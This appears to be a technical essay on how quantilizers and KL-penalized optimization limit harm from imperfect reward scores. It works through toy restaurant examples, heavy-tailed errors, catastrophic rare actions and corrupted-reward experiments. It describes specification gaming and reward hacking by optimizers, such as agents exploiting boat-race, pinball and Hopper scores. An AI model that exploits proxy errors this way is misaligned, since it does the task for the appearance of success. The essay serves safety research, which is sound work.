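# Heavy-tailed reward errors and rare catastrophic actions in quantilization and KL-regularized optimization

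## Imperfect scores, trusted distributions and heavy tails

Quantilization and KL regularization are two methods for limiting the harm an optimizing system can do when its score is wrong. Designers can rarely specify everything they want from a system, so they have it search for actions that score well on a measurable proxy. Both methods keep the search close to a pattern of behaviour the designers already trust, such as what a competent person would ordinarily do. The protection this gives depends on how often the score is wildly wrong and how much harm could come from actions that are very rare in the trusted pattern.

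### The score and its error

Suppose a visitor to a town picks a restaurant by its average star rating. The rating is the proxy score, U. What the visitor wants is a good meal, and the true utility, V, is how good the meal would be on the same five-point scale. The error X is the difference between them, so that

U = V + X.

The error X is near zero for an honest rating and large and positive when an owner buys reviews. A visitor who picks the top-rated entry selects for both V and X, because either one raises the rating U and the visitor cannot tell them apart from the rating alone. If V and X are independent and normally distributed with equal standard deviations, on average half of a rating's excess over the mean is error. If the standard deviation of X is twice that of V, the share rises to four fifths.

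The same thing happens in machine learning. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists several cases, including a program that learned to play a boat-racing game and got its highest score by circling to hit a single boost, without finishing the race. With language models, the score usually comes from a reward model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the reward model on human judgements of outputs, then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) points out that the reward model always contains some error, because data are limited and human judges have biases.

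Writing U as V + X assumes nothing, because X is defined as U − V. But several theorems also assume that X and V are independent, and Kwa and colleagues concede that real reward models seem to violate this. The restaurant example suggests one reason, since a bad cook has more incentive to buy reviews.

### Staying close to a base distribution

The trusted pattern of behaviour is a probability distribution over actions, called the base distribution P0. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) introduced quantilizers. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), describes one possible base in which actions are weighted by how likely a human is to perform them. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* defines the base more loosely, as outputs that people consider normal or unlikely to lead to doom. In RLHF, the base is the language model before training on the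 reward.

For the visitor, let P0 be where the town's residents eat, and let there be three restaurants.

| Restaurant | P0 | Rating U | Meal V | Error X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canteen | 0.70 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Bistro | 0.25 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Grill with bought reviews | 0.05 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

A visitor who copies the residents gets an average rating of 3.35 and an average meal quality of 3.15. A visitor who maximizes the rating always goes to the grill and gets a rating of 5 but a meal quality of 1.

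Let P be the distribution over actions after optimization. The density ratio P(a)/P0(a) is how many times more likely action a has become. For the maximizer it is 20 at the grill and 0 elsewhere. Its average under P0 is always 1, so an increase in one place has to come out of another. The KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler) condenses these ratios into one number, the average logarithm of the density ratio under P:

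KL(P‖P0) = Σ P(a) log [P(a)/P0(a)].

With natural logarithms, the maximizer's divergence is log 20, or about 3.0 nats. Because the divergence is an average over P, an action that P seldom takes adds little to it, even if the action's ratio is enormous. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies a related weakness in statistical learning theory, where KL-based measures can remain small while rare extreme events dominate the result.

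### Quantilizers, best-of-n and the KL penalty

A quantilizer ranks the actions by U, works down from the top until it has collected a fraction q of the base probability, and samples from P0 restricted to that portion. Carey gives the exact rule for a finite list. Every action above the threshold gets probability P0(a)/q, the action that straddles the threshold gets whatever remains, and everything below gets zero. With q = 0.2, the grill has base probability 0.05, so it gets 0.05/0.2 = 0.25, the bistro gets the remaining 0.75, and the canteen gets zero. Quantilization theory treats X as the hidden cost and assumes that it is never negative. Since no density ratio can exceed 1/q, the expected hidden cost of a quantilizer is then at most 1/q times that of its base. At q = 1 the quantilizer samples from P0 itself, and as q shrinks towards zero it becomes a maximizer over the actions that the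 base can take.

Best-of-n sampling draws n actions from P0 and keeps the one with the highest U. Let F(a) be the base probability of a score no higher than that of a, and F⁻(a) the probability of a strictly lower one. With finitely many actions and no tied scores, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive

P(a) = F(a)ⁿ − F⁻(a)ⁿ.

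For n = 4, the canteen wins only if all four draws are the canteen, which has probability 0.70⁴ = 0.24. The bistro wins with probability 0.95⁴ − 0.70⁴ = 0.57, and the grill with the remaining 0.19. An action can win only if it is among the n draws, so its density ratio is at most n. Many papers had assumed that the KL divergence of best-of-n equals log n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami and colleagues proved that this is only an upper bound and that the gap can grow without limit. With two equally likely outcomes, for example, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, however large n gets. For the restaurants, the formula gives 0.64 nats, while the true value is 0.46.

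The method usual in RLHF is to subtract a penalty from the score and choose the P that maximizes

E[U] − β·KL(P‖P0),

where β sets the price of moving away from the base. The solution multiplies each base probability by an exponential of the score and rescales, so that P(a) is proportional to P0(a)·exp(U(a)/β). At β = 1 the three restaurants have weights in the ratio 0.70 : 0.25e : 0.05e², which gives probabilities of 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. In practice, Kwa and colleagues note, developers often adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target, which amounts to setting a KL budget.

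| Method | Canteen | Bistro | Grill | Largest density ratio | KL (nats) | Mean U | Mean V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 3.35 | 3.15 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 3.7 | 0.46 | 3.95 | 3.20 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 5 | 1.23 | 4.25 | 3.25 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 4.2 | 0.25 | 3.81 | 2.97 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 10.3 | 1.11 | 4.38 | 2.32 |
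| Maximizer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 3.00 | 5 | 1 |

The quantilizer and the KL penalty at β = 0.5 are at similar distances from the base, 1.23 and 1.11 nats, but the visitor goes to the grill about twice as often under the penalty. A quantilizer caps the density ratio of each action, while the penalty controls only an average. This ranking depends heavily on the invented numbers, though. At q = 0.05 the quantilizer would choose the grill every time.

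### Heavy and light tails

We can see the worst error directly when there are only three restaurants, but with millions of possible outputs we need to describe how often errors of each size occur, and especially how quickly very large errors become rarer as their size increases.

Let F̄(x) be the probability that a variable exceeds x. The definition that Kwa and colleagues use makes a distribution heavy-tailed if, for every constant c > 0,

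e^(cx) · F̄(x) → ∞ as x → ∞.

A distribution has a heavy tail if its tail probability eventually exceeds any exponential decay, however slow, and a light tail if its tail probability falls at least as fast as some exponential. Outside such definitions, the term is used more loosely, and a book review from the Mathematical Association of America calls it fuzzy and dependent on context. The exponential is the natural dividing line here because the KL-penalized solution multiplies base probabilities by an exponential of the score.

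| Variable | Tail | Exceeds 10 | Exceeds 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | light | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | about 10⁻²¹⁷⁴ |
| Exponential, F̄(x) = e^(−x) | light | 1 in 22,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Stretched exponential, F̄(x) = e^(−√x) | heavy | 1 in 24 | 1 in 22,000 |
| Power law, F̄(x) = x⁻³ for x ≥ 1 | heavy | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Raising the threshold from 10 to 100 makes exceeding it a thousand times less likely for the power-law variable and about 10³⁹ times less likely for the exponential variable. Ordinary measures of spread do not reveal this difference. The power law in the table has a standard deviation of 0.87, less than that of the normal or the exponential variable. A thousand samples from it would more likely than not include a value above 10, but would almost certainly include none above 100.

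The stretched exponential is there because heavy tails come in degrees. Zhang and colleagues work with a family of distributions whose tails satisfy

P(|X| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(t/K)^θ)

for some scale K. The exponent θ is 2 for normal-like tails, 1 for exponential-like ones and below 1 for heavy ones. Power laws are heavier than anything this bound allows. That shows only far enough out: at 100 the stretched exponential in the table is still the more likely of the two heavy-tailed variables to exceed the mark, but at 10,000 its probability is 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ against 10⁻¹² for the power law.

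According to Nair, Wierman and Zwart's *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, samples from a normal distribution mostly lie close to the mean, whereas heavy-tailed samples often differ by orders of magnitude. The variance or even the mean of a heavy-tailed distribution may be infinite. IEEE's *Heavily-tailed distribution* notes that the largest observation is often comparable in size to the sum of all the others. When two independent heavy-tailed variables have a very large sum, the most likely cause is one extreme value rather than two moderately large ones.

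For U = V + X, this means that a very high score tends to come almost entirely from V or almost entirely from X, with the heavier-tailed term supplying most of the extremes. The post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, which models optimization as selection for a goal plus an independent error, therefore advises optimizing without holding back if the error is light-tailed and not optimizing too hard if it is heavy-tailed. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

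A language model that reads and writes text up to some maximum length has finitely many possible outputs, so its scores have a largest value and their distribution cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. Results about heavy tails therefore don't literally apply to it. In a footnote, Kwa and colleagues count a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed law describes it well over the range it covers. For example, a power law cut off at one million is bounded, but an optimizer that only reaches errors of a few thousand would never meet the bound. A theorem about scores that rise without limit then has to be read as a claim about scores that rise as far as the bound, so how reassuring the bound is depends on how high it is.

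### The tail of the error and the tail of the base

Two different things can go wrong far out in a distribution, and a guarantee against one may be no help with the other.

The tail of the error describes how large overestimates get, measured by how quickly P0(X > t) falls as t grows. A large overestimate need not cause harm. If a software fault gives the canteen a rating of 5,000, the error is 4,997, but the visitor still eats an ordinary meal and loses only the benefit of optimizing. In the extreme case, called catastrophic Goodhart, the proxy score rises without limit while true utility stays no better than under the base distribution.

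The tail of the base distribution consists of actions that are very improbable under P0, and the danger is that some of them do great harm. For example, the town could also have a shellfish stall that receives one in 10,000 resident visits, where a meal is so dangerous that V = −1,000. Even without optimization, the stall causes an average loss of 0.1 per resident visit. How optimization changes this loss depends on the stall's rating.

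Suppose the rating is 5. The error is then 1,005, by far the largest in town, so the rare catastrophe is also the largest rating error. The quantilizer with q = 0.2 multiplies the chance of a visit by five, which raises the average loss to 0.5. The KL penalty at β = 0.5 multiplies the chance by about ten, which raises the average loss to roughly 1.0.

Now suppose the rating is 1. The error is still 1,001, because the scale cannot represent how bad the stall is, but it does no damage because the stall never makes the shortlist. The quantilizer gives the stall probability zero, best-of-4 picks it only if all four draws are the stall (a probability of 10⁻¹⁶), and the KL penalty leaves it about one chance in three million. All three methods are therefore safer than copying the residents.

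A harmful rare action therefore becomes a danger of optimization when the proxy also ranks it highly. In MIRI's example of an agent told to make money on the stock market, a strategy that bankrupts the agent's own fund scores badly, so optimizing for profit avoids it. A strategy that makes a fortune by causing a market crash scores well, and its error is roughly the size of the damage. Here X is large because V is very low, so X and V cannot be independent, and theorems that assume independence do not cover this case.

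## A quantilizer facing a rare catastrophic action

Taylor's theorem limits a quantilizer's average hidden harm to 1/q times that of the base distribution. It holds even when the error depends on true utility, so it also covers the market crash. The limit protects well when the base distribution is very safe, but poorly when it has a small chance of producing a terrible action that also scores well.

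### The bound on expected cost

Let k be the average hidden cost under the base distribution, so that k = Σ P0(a)X(a). The proof starts from the cap of 1/q on every density ratio, which needs checking only for the action at the threshold. Because that action and the ones above it together have base probability of at least q, the probability left over for it cannot exceed P0(a)/q. X(a) is never negative, so we can multiply both sides of P(a) ≤ P0(a)/q by it and add up over all actions:

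Σ P(a)X(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ P0(a)X(a) = k/q.

Since V = U − X, the average true utility is at least the average score minus k/q. In MIRI's examples, sampling from the top 10% of actions does on average at most 10 times as much harm as sampling from the base distribution, and sampling from the top 1% does at most 100 times as much.

For the restaurants, k is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, so at q = 0.2 the bound is 1.0. The quantilizer goes to the grill a quarter of the time and loses 0.25 × 4 = 1.0 on average, which equals the bound.

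The proof uses only the average of X, so the factor of 1/q is the same for a heavy-tailed cost as for a light-tailed cost with the same average.

### Why no other rule scores higher

Copying the base also satisfies the cost bound, so the bound alone is no reason to prefer a quantilizer. The reason is the companion result that quantilizers "maximize expected utility subject to a conservative cost constraint", as Taylor states in the title of a September 2015 post listed in GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* index.

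Suppose that some rule P keeps its average cost within 1/q times the base's for every possible non-negative cost. Then none of its density ratios can exceed 1/q. To see why, put all the hidden cost on a single action a, with X(a) = k/P0(a), and let every other action cost nothing. The base's average cost is k, while the rule's is

P(a)X(a) = k · P(a)/P0(a).

A density ratio above 1/q at any action would therefore break the guarantee. If the rule takes an action that the base never takes, that action's cost can be arbitrarily large without changing k.

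The quantilizer has the highest average score possible under this cap. It assigns the top-ranked action its full allowance of P0(a)/q, then does the same for each action down the ranking in turn until the probabilities add up to one. Any other allocation leaves some probability on a lower-scoring action while a higher-scoring one is still below its cap, so moving that probability to the higher-scoring action would raise the average.

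Carey argues that a method that maximizes a weighted sum of the score and closeness to demonstrations has no limit on its possible loss if it picks a single action from a continuum. The chosen action then has a base probability of zero, so the loss is unbounded however much weight the designers give to imitation. A quantilizer avoids this problem because it samples its action.

The result applies to designers who know only the hidden cost's average under the base distribution. Designers who know more about which actions are costly can sometimes do better with another rule.

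### Choosing q against the worst case

We can also derive the quantilizer from a game. The designer chooses P, and an adversary who knows P then distributes the hidden cost, subject only to X ≥ 0 and a base average of at most k. The designer wants the P that solves

max over P, min over X, of E_P[U − X].

The adversary does best by putting all the cost on the action with the largest density ratio. If that ratio is r, the average cost is k·r, and the designer is left with

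E_P[U] − k·r.

This objective resembles the one with a KL penalty, except that it penalizes the largest density ratio r instead of the average log ratio. The logarithm of r is the Rényi divergence of infinite order. For r = 1/q, the best P is the q-quantilizer, so the designer only has to choose the q that maximizes the guarantee M(q) − k/q, where M(q) is the quantilizer's average score.

| q | Average score M(q) | Cost bound k/q | Guaranteed average meal |
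|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copy the residents) | 3.35 | 0.20 | 3.15 |
| 0.5 | 3.70 | 0.40 | 3.30 |
| 0.3 | 4.17 | 0.67 | 3.50 |
| 0.2 | 4.25 | 1.00 | 3.25 |
| 0.05 (always the grill) | 5.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |

The best choice for the visitor is q = 0.3, which excludes the canteen and keeps all of the bistro. A designer needs an estimate of k to choose q. If every action scored the same, copying the base would be best, since optimizing would gain nothing. If k were zero, the designer could let q shrink towards zero, because the base's actions would have no hidden cost.

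If the actions form a continuum, k is above zero, and the base's average score is finite, shrinking q toward zero is always a mistake. The product q·M(q) tends to zero as q shrinks, so k/q eventually outgrows M(q) and the guarantee falls without limit. This holds even for a score with a power-law tail and a finite average.

### One chance in a million

Suppose the base takes a catastrophic action with probability one in a million, and the proxy ranks this action above all others. One such action might be building a full maximizer. MIRI discusses the objection that an agent aiming only for a good enough result might do this, since maximizing is an effective way to get good results. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid delegating to a maximizer if doing so is bizarre under its base distribution. The cost bound supports a weaker claim, that the quantilizer delegates at most 1/q times as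 often as the base does. Whether that is rare enough depends on q and on how often the base delegates.

At q = 0.1%, the probability of the catastrophic action rises from one in a million to one in a thousand per decision. If the quantilizer samples afresh each time, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 1,000 independent decisions is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 63%.

A system that copied the base would have a chance of about 0.1% over the same 1,000 decisions.

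| q | Chance per decision | Chance of at least one catastrophe in 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (copy the base) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| 0.01% | 1 in 100 | 99.996% |
| 0.0001% or less | 1 | certain |

Once q is no larger than the action's base probability, this one action fills the entire top fraction, and the quantilizer takes it on the first decision, just as a maximizer would. Making q tiny can also lose the benefit of optimizing if the highest scores are mostly error. A KL budget limits only an average, so it sets no fixed limit on how much an action's base probability can be multiplied.

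This is consistent with the theorem. If the catastrophe has cost C, then k is C/1,000,000, and the quantilizer's average cost of C/1,000 per decision is exactly k/q. The problem is that k is large. If C is one billion, copying the base has an average cost of 1,000 per decision, even though a thousand observed decisions would most likely show no cost.

If the base takes the catastrophic action with probability ε, the chance of a catastrophe over N independent decisions is about Nε/q while that number is small. Keeping this chance to 1% over 1,000 decisions at q = 0.1% requires an ε of at most one in 100 million. Observation alone could hardly establish that ε is so low, because 95% confidence would require about 300 million decisions by the base without a catastrophe. Designers would need another reason to believe the base is that safe, such as an understanding of why it never takes the action.

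The calculation also assumes that the harm comes from a single decision. Suppose instead that the harm requires ten particular steps in a row, each of which the base takes independently with probability 1%. If the proxy ranks each step at the top, a quantilizer with q = 10% takes each with probability 10%. The base completes the sequence with probability 10⁻²⁰ and the quantilizer with probability 10⁻¹⁰, which is ten billion times higher, even though no single decision has a density ratio above ten. According to MIRI, Taylor's paper shows that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

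A designer can avoid the multiplication by quantilizing once, over whole plans, so that the factor of 1/q applies only once. But at q = 10%, the agent can choose only from the best tenth of the plans that the base would produce. This may be enough for stacking blocks, but curing cancer probably requires a plan that no ordinary person would produce even in ten million attempts.

### When the score can also be too low

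The proof multiplied an inequality by X(a), which is valid only if X(a) is never negative. This assumes that no action is better than its score. Real scores leave out benefits as well as harms, and a hidden benefit can mask a hidden cost when X(a) is averaged over the base distribution.

Suppose that a town's ratings are one point too low for nearly every meal, but that one resident visit in a thousand is to a place whose rating is 1,000 points too high. The average error under the base is only 0.001. If that place has the highest rating, a quantilizer with q = 1% goes there 10% of the time, and its average error is 99.1. The bound from the original theorem would have been 0.1.

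Carey extends the theorem to cover this case. If no score is too low by more than c, then X + c is never negative and has a base average of k + c. Applying the original bound to X + c and subtracting c again gives

E_P[X] ≤ k/q + (1/q − 1)c.

In the example, this bound is 0.1 + 99 = 99.1, and the example again meets it exactly. At q = 1%, each point of possible hidden benefit weakens the guarantee by 99 points.

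If hidden costs and hidden benefits are both unlimited, only a rule that copies the base has any guarantee. Carey's proof uses the fact that any other rule takes some action a more often than the base does and some action b less often. The proof assigns a hidden cost of α/P0(a) to a and a hidden benefit of α/P0(b) to b. Under the base, these cancel on average. Under the rule, the average cost is α times the difference between the density ratios at a and b, which grows without limit as α does. Part of this loss comes from taking b less often and so losing a benefit that the score left out.

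Carey also considers the opposite restriction, where hidden benefits can be unlimited but no score is too high by more than c. Maximizing then guarantees at least the highest score minus c, and copying the base guarantees the average score minus k. No quantilizer can improve on the better of these two guarantees. An adversary can put a cost of c on every action except the one whose probability the quantilizer has reduced the most, and give that action enough hidden benefit to bring the base's average net cost back to k. The quantilizer can then guarantee only a weighted average of the copying guarantee and something no better than the maximizing guarantee.

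In the restaurant example, the quantilizer's guarantee depends heavily on which restriction holds. If the visitor knows that no meal is better than its rating, a quantilizer with q = 0.3 guarantees an average of 3.50. If the visitor knows only that ratings are never more than four points too high, the same quantilizer guarantees 0.17, because the canteen it leaves out might be much better than its rating. Copying the residents guarantees 3.15 and maximizing guarantees 1.

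| What the designer knows about X | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed average of V |
|---|---|---|
| Never below 0 | Quantilizer, with the best q | M(q) − k/q |
| Never below −c | Quantilizer, with the best q | M(q) − k/q − (1/q − 1)c |
| Never above c | Maximizing or copying the base | The larger of max U − c and M(1) − k |
| No limit either way | Copying the base | M(1) − k |

Every entry that contains k also depends on the base's average cost being finite. If the probability of a cost above t is 1/t for every t above 1, half of all costs are below 2, but the average is infinite, so the quantilizer's bound is infinite too. Carey argues for a small k on the grounds that a good teacher may leave some requirement out of the score but will still respect it in the demonstrations. This is plausible for mistakes that competent people recognize and avoid, but less plausible for actions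 that looked harmless to the people who took them, or that did no harm at the rate people took them.

Assuming that the score omits only harms may be reasonable for a narrow task. But an agent whose actions have wide and lasting effects could cause unexpected benefits as well as harms, so the last row of the table seems more realistic for such an agent.

### Cutting off the top of the ranking

If the catastrophic action is at the top of the ranking, an obvious fix is to exclude the highest-ranked actions. For instance, an agent could sample between the 90th and 99th percentiles, or take the action at the 99th percentile.

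Discarding the highest-scoring actions works well in the one-in-a-million example. If the designer discards the top 0.001% of base probability and samples from the rest of the top 0.1%, the quantilizer can no longer choose the catastrophic action, and it loses only a hundredth of the base probability it would have sampled from. The average score hardly falls unless the discarded scores were enormous.

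Against an adversary, though, the cut slightly weakens the guarantee. The same total probability is spread over a narrower band, so the largest density ratio rises from 1,000 to about 1,010. The average score also drops. If the catastrophic action ranks slightly lower, say at the 99.95th percentile, the cut doesn't remove it and makes it 1% more likely. Taking a single action at a chosen percentile is worse still, because the density ratio is then one divided by that action's base probability, and this ratio could be a million or more.

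So cutting off the top makes sense only for a designer who knows that errors concentrate there. This is often a reasonable belief, since an extreme score is some evidence of a large error. If the score becomes unreliable quickly enough as it rises, the best rule does leave out the top. A designer who knew the full distributions of V and of an independent error X could even calculate the best percentile and take the action there every time. But small mistakes about the tail of the error can change that percentile a great deal, and the tail is where data are least informative.

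Another variant admits every action whose score is within some margin of the maximum, instead of the top-scoring actions that make up a fixed fraction of base probability. This excludes mediocre actions more reliably but does not cap density ratios. If the catastrophe scores 100 and everything else scores below 50, a margin of 10% admits only the catastrophe.

### Experiments with corrupted rewards

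GreaterWrong describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. An approximate version for a language model would draw outputs from the base, score them, and keep one whose score exceeds an estimated threshold. This takes about 1/q draws for each output kept. The experiments below use much simpler systems.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that move between states and observe a reward between 0 and 1 in each. In a corrupt state, the observed reward differs from the true one. The paper proves that if corruption is unrestricted, every agent's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible agent. This is because for any world there is another with the same observations but with every true reward r replaced by 1 − r, so an agent that does well in one does badly in the other.

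They therefore assume that at most a fraction f of the states are corrupt. Their quantilizing agent wanders until it has visited every state, picks one at random from all those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. They also assume that good states are plentiful, so that at least a fraction 1 − δ of all states pass the threshold. At worst, the corrupt states all pass and have a true reward of 0. The average true reward is then at least

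δ · (1 − f/(1 − δ)).

This is largest at δ = 1 − √f, where it equals (1 − √f)². If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the agent loses at most 0.06 per step compared with an agent that knows the true rewards. Under the same conditions, agents that maximize observed reward can lose nearly 1 per step.

A corrupt state in this model wastes the agent's time but does no lasting damage, because the theorem excludes traps by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent visits every state, including the corrupt ones, before it chooses. If one of those states were catastrophic, the agent would cause the catastrophe while exploring.

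The risk also depends on what the agent randomizes over. Everitt and colleagues give an example with one action that leads to a good state and many actions that lead to a corrupt one. An agent that randomizes over actions nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, while their quantilizer, which samples over states, ends up there half the time. In the terms of Taylor's theorem, the two agents have different base distributions, and the corrupt state is not rare under the first agent's.

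The experiment used a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles gave 0.1. Each agent completed 100 runs of a million steps each. The comparison agents were Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action, and a softmax version that chooses actions more randomly.

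| Average true reward | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |
| Even choice among goal and corrupt tiles (calculated) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilizers did far better in most settings. Their results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.45, because an agent that settles on one tile may or may not have settled on the corrupt one. All three thresholds admit the same tiles, so an ideal quantilizer would match the last row at each of them. The measured results come fairly close with two or four goals, but with one goal they are far too low at δ = 0.5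 and 0.8, so the agents in those runs cannot have been choosing evenly between the two tiles.

Carey tested quantilizers on more complex tasks, using human demonstrations as the base. He modified three standard environments so that the score differed from the true objective:

- In Mountain Car, the score was how far right the car was, while the true objective was to reach the finish quickly. He used 901 demonstrations.
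- In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the score was how far the robot leaned forward, while the true objective was to stay up and travel forward. He used 3,835 demonstrations.
- In Video Pinball, the score was the game's own, while the true objective subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. He used 380 demonstrations.

Carey trained one network to imitate all the demonstrations and others to imitate only the top-scoring fraction q, with q as low as 0.01. He compared these with reinforcement learning agents that maximized the score. The maximizers exploited the score in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers got a higher true reward than the maximizers every time.

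The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better than imitation, but those with larger q were not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers were somewhat worse. Yet Taylor's guarantee applied only in Video Pinball, because it was the only one of the three tasks in which the error could never be negative. Carey notes that his quantilizers had only samples from the base distribution and only approximated the target distribution. There may have been too few samples, since the top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games.

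## How far a KL budget can raise a rare catastrophic action

A KL budget limits how probable any single event can become, although it doesn't cap density ratios. The limit is loose for rare events. With a budget of 10 nats, an action's probability can rise from one in a billion under the base distribution to about 50%. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence from the base could raise it only to about 2 in 100,000.

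### The cost of raising one event

Let A be the catastrophic action, p its probability under the base and x its probability after optimization. If we sort all actions into two groups, A and everything else, the divergence splits into three parts:

KL(P‖P0) = d(x‖p) + x · (divergence within A) + (1 − x) · (divergence within the rest),

where

d(x‖p) = x log(x/p) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − p)).

The last two parts compare how P and P0 spread their probability inside each group. Neither can be negative, so raising the probability of A from p to x requires a KL divergence of at least d(x‖p) nats. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which implies that grouping outcomes never increases a KL divergence.

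*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) uses the same split for language-model agents, where many texts can carry out one action. The p of a catastrophic action must therefore be the total probability of all the texts that would cause it.

The last two parts are zero if P keeps the base's relative probabilities inside each group. P therefore uses the least KL divergence to raise A's probability to x when it takes A with probability x and otherwise behaves exactly like the base. An overseer who saw only the decisions in which P did not take A would find no sign of optimization.

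*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the formula to AI decision support to calculate what budget could reverse a model's usual choice. If the model normally picks one of two options 90% of the time, reducing that to 50% requires 0.51 nats. The required budget grows only logarithmically as the usual choice nears certainty. Once the alternative is rare, making it ten times rarer adds just 1.15 nats to the budget needed to raise it to 50%.

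### One chance in a billion

The table shows the highest probability that an action with p of one in a billion can reach. The last column applies the quantilizer's cap of 1/q with q = e^(−budget), because a quantilizer's KL divergence is log(1/q) when its top fraction contains only whole actions.

| KL budget (nats) | Highest probability under the budget | Highest probability under a quantilizer at the same KL |
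|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08% | 1.0 in a billion |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 1.1 in a billion |
| 1 | 5.9% | 2.7 in a billion |
| 5 | 27% | 1.5 in 10 million |
| 10 | 52% | 2.2 in 100,000 |
| 20 | 97% | 49% |
| 20.7 | 100% | 100% |

The two columns are equal at a KL budget of log(1/p), or 20.7 nats, the smallest budget that can make the action certain. At smaller budgets, the quantilizer is safer, usually by several orders of magnitude.

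A safer base helps the two methods very differently. Since d(x‖p) is at least x log(1/p) − log 2, a budget of K nats limits x to

x ≤ (K + 0.69)/log(1/p).

If the action's base probability p falls a thousandfold, to one in a trillion, the highest probability a quantilizer can give it at 10 nats also falls a thousandfold. Under a KL budget of 10 nats, the highest probability falls only from 52% to 39%. To keep it below 1% with that budget, p would have to be about 10⁻⁴³⁷.

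Keeping the one-in-a-billion action below one in a million requires a much smaller budget, about 6 millionths of a nat, which leaves almost no room to optimize. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of K changes the probability of any event by at most √(K/2). Here that is 0.0017, so the average of a bounded score can rise by at most 0.17% of its range. A quantilizer with q = 0.1% keeps the action within the same limit at a divergence of 6.9 nats.

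These are worst cases, and an optimizer may stay far below them. In the restaurant example, the KL-penalized policy at β = 0.5 had a divergence of 1.11 nats. A budget of that size could raise visits to the shellfish stall from one in 10,000 to 17%, but when the stall was rated 5, the actual figure was about 0.1% because the stall shared its top rating with the grill.

### What the KL-penalized optimum does

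The bound covers every P within the budget, but a KL penalty selects one P in particular, which multiplies the base by exp(U/β) and rescales. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof. Let P* be this distribution and Z the average of exp(U/β) under the base. Then, for any P,

E_P[U] − β·KL(P‖P0) = β log Z − β·KL(P‖P*).

Only the last term depends on P, and it is largest when P = P*. The proof is valid only if Z is finite, which is true whenever the score is bounded above.

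The density ratio of an action a is exp(U(a)/β)/Z. If the scores span a range R, then Z is at least exp(min U/β), and so

P*(a)/P0(a) ≤ exp(R/β).

A fixed penalty on a bounded score therefore caps every density ratio at exp(R/β), just as a quantilizer caps it at 1/q. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the cap is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, the same as for a quantilizer with q = e⁻¹⁰. Halving β squares the cap, whereas halving q only doubles a quantilizer's cap.

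The same formula gives two tighter bounds. By Jensen's inequality, Z is at least exp(mean U/β), so we can replace R with the gap between the top score and the base's average score. Z is also at least exp(U(a)/β) times the base probability of scoring at least as high as a, so the density ratio of a cannot exceed one divided by that probability for any β. If the base has a 1% chance of choosing an action that scores at least as high as the catastrophe, KL-regularized optimization can make the catastrophe at most 100 times more likely.

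The danger is greatest when the catastrophe scores well and nothing else does. Suppose it scores 1 and every other action scores 0. A formula from Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, then gives its probability after optimization:

x = p·e^(1/β) / (1 − p + p·e^(1/β)).

| β | Cap on density ratios | Probability of the action | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
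| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 in a billion | 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 2.2 in 100,000 | 0.0002 |
| 0.05 | 490 million | 33% | 6.1 |
| 0.04 | 72 billion | 98.6% | 20.4 |

Because all the other actions have the same reward, the KL-penalized optimum keeps their relative probabilities unchanged. It is therefore the minimum-KL policy described above, and it reaches the worst case here.

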